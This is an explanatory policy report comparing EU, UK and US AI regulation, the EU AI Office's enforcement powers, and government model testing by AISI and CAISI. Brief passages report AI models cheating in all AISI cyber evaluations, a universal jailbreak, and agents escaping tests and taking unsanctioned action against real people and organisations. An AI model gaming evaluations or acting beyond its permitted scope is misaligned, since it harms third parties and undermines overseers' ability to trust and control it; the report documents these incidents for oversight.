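### Rules for uses of AI

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- *Prohibited practices.* The Act bans nine. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime, and, with a few exceptions, reading people's emotions at work or in schools.
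- *High-risk systems.* Companies may sell these, but only if they meet detailed requirements.
- *Systems with transparency duties.* These include chatbots and tools that make synthetic content, to which Article 50 applies.
- *Everything else.* The Act adds almost no duties for these systems. The Commission believes that most AI poses little or no risk.

Some bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for missing people or prevent a terrorist attack, but they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The bans go further than those in Texas, several of which depend on intent. The EU prohibits certain manipulative techniques if distorting people's behaviour is either the purpose or the effect, so a company that uses them can break the law without meaning to cause harm.

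A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose that the Act lists, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or judging whether someone should get a loan.

Once the postponed rules apply, a developer of software that marks university entrance exams, for example, will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, check it for bias, test it before release and document the work. If a university relies on the software to reject a candidate, the candidate can ask for a clear explanation of the software's role in the decision.

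Much of this resembles the method in the NIST framework, and neither the Act nor the framework specifies how much bias is too much. The developer must choose suitable measures and thresholds before testing and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An American company may skip any step of NIST's method, but a regulator in the EU will be able to challenge the developer's judgement, fine the developer, and order it to fix or withdraw the system.

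A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The developer decides whether its own system qualifies, so it has an incentive to decide that it does. But it must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and a regulator can overrule it.

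### Duties for general-purpose models

A developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every use to which its customers will put it, so the Act regulates the model as well. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language. Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of such a model four duties:

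- *Technical documentation.* The provider records how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and gives this to regulators on request.
- *Information for other developers.* Companies that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
- *Copyright policy.* The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have opted out of such use.
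- *Training summary.* The provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model.

A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to meet the documentation and information duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

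That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53, so the EU's stricter rules can apply to more models. They also have no equivalent of California's $500 million revenue test. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, which helps because training compute is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do.

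Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- *Evaluation.* They test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- *Risk assessment and mitigation.* They assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.
- *Incident reporting.* They track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
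- *Cybersecurity.* They protect the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is much broader than the cyber capabilities that matter under Trump's June 2026 order. It also includes the dangers in California's definition of catastrophic risk and adds threats to fundamental rights, which that definition leaves out.

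Several of these duties, including those on red-teaming and protecting model weights, give legal force to promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. The Act requires less public disclosure than California's law, which makes large developers publish a safety framework and a risk report with each new model. Under Articles 53 and 55, developers must publish only the training summary, so European regulators can learn a great deal about a model that the public cannot.

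Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. California's definition does not cover breaches of rights. Neither law clearly covers every near miss, such as an agent that escapes from a test and does no serious damage.

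### The Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out these duties in a few lines, and phrases such as "adequate level" of cybersecurity leave developers to guess what a regulator will accept. In July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to provide the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

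The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Oliver and Bommasani, describes the three measures in the transparency chapter.

Under the Act, the Code should help developers identify the kinds of systemic risk their models pose and where those risks come from. It should also set out how to assess, manage and document them, with measures proportionate to each risk's severity and likelihood. The regulator can use the Code as a benchmark for a developer's safety framework, whereas a company writing a framework under California's law has more freedom to decide what counts as good practice.

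Some politicians who had negotiated the Act thought a draft of the Code was too weak. Seven members of the European Parliament complained that the draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing the Code gives a company more legal certainty. Signatories may rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that does not sign must follow the same law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, show its compliance by other means. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments a company made under the Code.

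Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the initial list. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

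Meta did sign the White House Accord a year later. Unlike the Code, the Accord has no law behind it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have started to apply. It left the rules for general-purpose models largely alone:

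| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No change, except for a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking content from older systems |
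| Ban on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to the fact that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and neither were some of the national bodies that would supervise those systems. The Commission had proposed that the new start dates depend on when this support was ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but they will have to comply on that date even if the standards are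 late again.

The European Parliament proposed the new ban. It covers AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as "nudifier" apps do, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. It can also apply to general image generators. A provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

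Other changes reduced the burden on companies. They must still support the development of AI knowledge among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a "sufficient" level of it. A feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety part unless its failure would endanger people. According to Mondaq (2026), AI in machinery is no longer directly covered by the high-risk rules, and the Commission can instead set requirements through the EU's existing machinery law.

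### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to take these steps:

1. *Talk.* The Office discusses problems with the developer informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice".
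2. *Request information.* The developer must hand over its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance.
3. *Evaluate the model.* If the information is insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts.
4. *Require changes.* The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
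5. *Fine the developer.* The limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code for an evaluation, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Neither Trump's June order nor British law gives the government a comparable power.

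The EU does not require a licence, and a developer normally needs no approval before it releases a model. But in urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The developer has more protection against a fine. The Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

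These fines are much larger than California's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion. The AI Act's highest fines are for prohibited practices, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. Giving misleading information to a national authority can cost €7.5 million or 1%. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the AI Office handles systems made by the same company as their underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

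The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the office had already sent them, so the later date may be when the Commission made them public.

The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it did not name. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined the informal dialogues. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

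The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean a company has broken the law. A Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission was also in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins during testing, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The AI Office may have too few staff to use its powers fully. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent experts can help the Office and formally alert it to a dangerous model.

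### Too much regulation, or too little?

Some critics think the Act's high-risk rules demand too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) sees "overregulation" in them and considers the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because it mostly gives the EU more time. Raposo is largely right about the Omnibus, since companies will still need the same risk management, documentation and checks, only later. But the changes for machinery and safety parts do reduce what the Act covers.

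The Commission says the high-risk rules are needed because existing laws are not enough. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone who loses a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. This is a good argument for requiring documentation and explanations when AI helps decide what happens to people. It is less persuasive for products such as machines, which already had to meet safety rules. The Omnibus partly reflects this by moving AI in machinery to the machinery law.

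The delay could also be criticized for the opposite reason, that it weakens the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission itself described the high-risk requirements as a way to make AI systems on the EU market safe, transparent and reliable. For systems with a listed use, people will now wait 16 months longer for those protections.

Some systems may never have to meet the requirements. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Exam software that a company launches in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if the company makes no significant changes to its design. If the system is intended for use by a public authority, the company must make it comply by August 2030. Before the Omnibus, this exemption would have covered only systems launched before August 2026.

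The Commission justified the delay by arguing that companies could not reasonably comply until standards and supervisors were ready. According to the final law, the changes make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" that the Act seeks. That is mostly true of the requirements that will eventually apply, but protection is lower until they do, and for systems launched in the meantime. The delay weakens the EU's oversight of frontier models less, because the AI Office's powers over them took effect on schedule.

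## What do government testing institutes do, and who gets to test a model?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models under agreements with developers, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. The White House reversed the request within weeks, but AISI still has no legal right to access models.

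### How a government test works

A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to the model, sometimes in a version that the public will never see. Developers frequently give CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards include the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about whether it could help, so they measure its abilities and its safeguards separately.

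The institute then gives the model tasks to complete. AISI tests models' skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as their autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its hacking tasks range from short puzzles that each test one skill to a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

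On a cyber range, AISI measures how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished one such range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps helps testers distinguish a model that fails immediately from one that nearly succeeds.

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. AISI has found that models' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that allows too little can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so testers have to read records of what a model did as well as count its successes.

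Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found. In a written answer to Parliament in March, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that before releasing their models, developers had fixed many flaws AISI had found (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This is direct evidence that testing can make models safer, although it comes from the government that runs the institute.

AISI cannot require a company to let it test a fix. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards that works for many different requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the public had to rely on its word because AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

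### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

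Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the systems in the research part of the network and gave it no other help. These results come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

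| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do better with a larger budget or human guidance. But several test conditions made the task easier. The models ran without their usual safeguards and faced no human defenders. A setup error also let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. The results may therefore overstate how easily the models could attack a well-defended company.

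Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer, because the older model failed every time. But AISI may struggle to build new tests fast enough. The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, and a test that every leading model passes cannot show which is the most capable. AISI plans an updated version with two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

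### How the two institutes changed

The UK founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit on AI safety. The US AI Safety Institute followed in February 2024, and that April the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models.

According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not given the British institute access to models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute that covered models before and after release. Jackson reports that the US institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

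Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also removed references to "unequal outcomes" from its website and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Fortune (2025) reports that it gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

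"Security" in AISI's name covers more than protection from criminals and hostile states. The institute kept its work on loss of control, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*).

Transformer saw the name change mainly as an attempt to please Trump, but also as a sensible move to focus on the most serious risks. AISI did not completely abandon wider questions, and has since published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI affects productivity at work.

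The US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop ways of measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

CAISI also helps the government understand how American AI compares with other countries' AI. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities.

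On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day.

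### The dispute over access in 2026

AISI still had early access to important American models in the first half of 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The US government had begun to restrict foreign access by then. That month, export controls required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

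Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for testing. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

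AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more American and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

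On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

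The American position has some logic, since the US government has reason to want time to repair its own systems before more people can use a model that finds software flaws. The 30-day access under the June 2026 order likewise puts it ahead of other trusted partners. But if US officials test a model quickly, Britain's AISI can still examine it before release, which might explain how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra under the policy the official described. AISI had no chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before release.

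A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September. The UK government publicly played down the request's effect and stressed its close work with Washington, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations promoting a leading role for AISI.

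On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. The next day he announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited talks with the US government and developers, held at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland.

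Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access to the current generation but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

### What testing by consent cannot guarantee

AISI needs cooperation from the developer and, in practice, from the developer's government. The two institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but the agreement did not prevent the White House's request.

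In February 2025 the British minister Peter Kyle told The Times that the UK would make its voluntary testing agreements compulsory by law, and that he was confident Trump would not object. Parliament has not passed such a law, although MPs have since proposed a legal power to demand access. A law would help more if a company itself refused access than if the US government told an American company not to share its model. The EU has stronger powers, but they might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because they cover models on the EU market and Anthropic initially offered this one only to US organisations.

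The public may not learn when an institute does not test a model. In January 2026 the British government declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The government may have good commercial or security reasons for this, but it means outsiders cannot easily tell whether the voluntary system is working.

AISI needs no permission to test models whose weights are public. In 2026, it found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer never shares a closed model with AISI, it may have to wait several months to study similar abilities in an open model, which attackers can also use by then.

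Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and tightened its security. Before handing over a powerful model, a developer could reasonably ask for proof that the tester can contain it safely. Models also reached outside systems during tests by American companies, so the incident is not a reason to prefer American testers.

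Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued in July, before the dispute over Mythos 5.1, that keeping models from allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need to respond together to a global crisis, and does not make the United States better prepared for one. The argument is strongest for long or indefinite delays. Giving American testers access a few days earlier would affect AISI's work little if it still had enough time to test before release.

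### The international network

Ten members work together on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members discussed a new name in 2025 after the British and American institutes changed theirs, but some objected (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They adopted the current name that December, when the UK became the network's coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The name includes neither "safety" nor "security", which may have made it easier for governments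 with different priorities to accept.

Members have also run tests together. In July 2025, AISI reported on a joint exercise to improve tests of AI agents. The exercise covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Such work matters because two institutes can reach different results on the same model if they give it different amounts of computing power or score its answers differently.

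The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests that suit their question, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued separately that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model.

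The members do not all have the same aims. CAISI participates partly to promote practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, while the UK emphasises public trust and wider use of AI. Sharing methods does not give members a right to test one another's models. When the White House asked American companies to make AISI wait, the UK was coordinating the network and the United States was a member.

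## How are the same AI systems treated in Washington, London and Brussels?

The same AI system can face quite different rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. All three prohibit discrimination in hiring, but they differ on who must check for it. A large model can fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but still be below California's threshold. When AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, the EU turned to its AI Act, American authorities relied mostly on older laws and voluntary promises, and the UK began drafting new powers.

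### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer with offices in London, Paris and New York City uses the same software to rank job applicants. Of the 500 men and 500 women who apply, the software shortlists 150 men (30%) and 105 women (21%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, though the employer may be able to justify the difference.

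In London, a rejected woman could rely on the Equality Act 2010. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a practice applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer would have to show that the ranking was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as finding people who can do the job. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation. But no AI-specific law makes a private employer audit the software or publish the results, so she may never learn about the gap.

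She can also use her data protection rights to contest a fully automated rejection, but not if a recruiter genuinely considers her application before deciding. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let organisations automate more of their decisions but kept these rights.

In Paris, EU laws on discrimination and data protection already give her similar rights. The AI Act will add duties for the developer and the employer, because sorting job applications is a high-risk use under the Act. The exemption for tools that pose little risk does not cover profiling, which includes ranking applicants by their personal characteristics. The developer will have to check the software for bias before selling it. The employer will have to assign competent staff to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it.

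These duties do not start until 2 December 2027, and software already on the market by then can remain exempt until its design changes significantly. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned most software that reads people's emotions at work. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so the employer cannot score applicants on how enthusiastic they look in a video interview.

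In New York, the woman could sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This federal law prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude one sex, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so she would probably have to sue without the government's help. Some states and cities have added rules of their own:

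- *New York City, since 2023.* An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the impact ratios and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.
- *California, since October 2025.* State regulations spell out how discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools, and employers must keep the related records for four years.
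- *Illinois, since January 2026.* An employer must tell applicants when it uses AI in hiring. It may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if it did not intend one.

New York City sets no minimum impact ratio. The employer could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, although anyone who sued could cite the figure.

An applicant might therefore win a discrimination claim based on the ratio in all three places. In London, the applicant has to suspect a problem and challenge it. New York City makes the employer pay someone to measure the gap, and the EU will make the developer look for it before the software reaches the employer. The EU's approach should catch more problems early, but for now it protects applicants less than New York City's does, because its duties have not taken effect.

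### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have been the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required employers to run risk management programmes, assess their tools' impact and review them every year, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027.

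The new law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, including by ranking or scoring them. An employer must give applicants clear notice that it uses such software. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a review by a trained person with authority to overrule the software, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) explains. The law no longer exempts small businesses, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

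These rights help an applicant whose record contains a mistake. They help less with the gap between men and women, because each woman learns only about her own rejection and the law no longer requires the employer to assess the tool for discrimination.

It is uncertain how soon Colorado will enforce its law. xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended. The attorney general nevertheless scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance deadline for companies, so an employer would be unwise to rely on the suspension.

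California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day and apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover an employer whose recruiter understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and can overrule the result, but Colorado's rules do. When California's rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's, since a business must usually let them opt out or appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job and that work without unlawful discrimination.

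### One model and two compute thresholds

Hiring rules depend on what people use a system for. Many rules for the most capable models depend on how much computing power went into training. Developers can estimate this with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them the formula should count only those.

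A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but 36% of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's after about 42 trillion.

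EU law presumes that this model poses systemic risk, so the extra duties of Article 55 apply. California, New York and Illinois do not class it as a frontier model, regardless of its developer's revenue. The compute figure has no legal effect in the UK, which has no compute threshold, or under US federal policy, because Trump's June order relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

The laws also count computing power slightly differently. The AI Act's introductory text includes computing used for activities meant to improve a model before release, such as initial training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's law counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

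This could matter for a model near a threshold. Suppose the developer spends another 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, bringing the total to 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still below California's threshold. If the developer also used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to generate synthetic training data, the total under the EU's counting method would be 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>. California's interpretation of its law would then determine whether the model counted as a frontier model there.

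### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes training after the initial stage. Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

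Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also published evidence that initial training is a poor guide to ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also about equal after initial training, but scored 127 and 142.5. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains like these without changing the results of initial training.

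A model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a frontier model under California's law, so its developer does not have to publish a risk report for it or report critical incidents involving it. The company may still count as a frontier developer if it has started training another model above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the duties that apply to individual models would not cover most of that year's Claude models.

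Anthropic has recommended since June that laws for large developers use 10<sup>25</sup> instead. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal goes against the company's interests, which makes it more credible.

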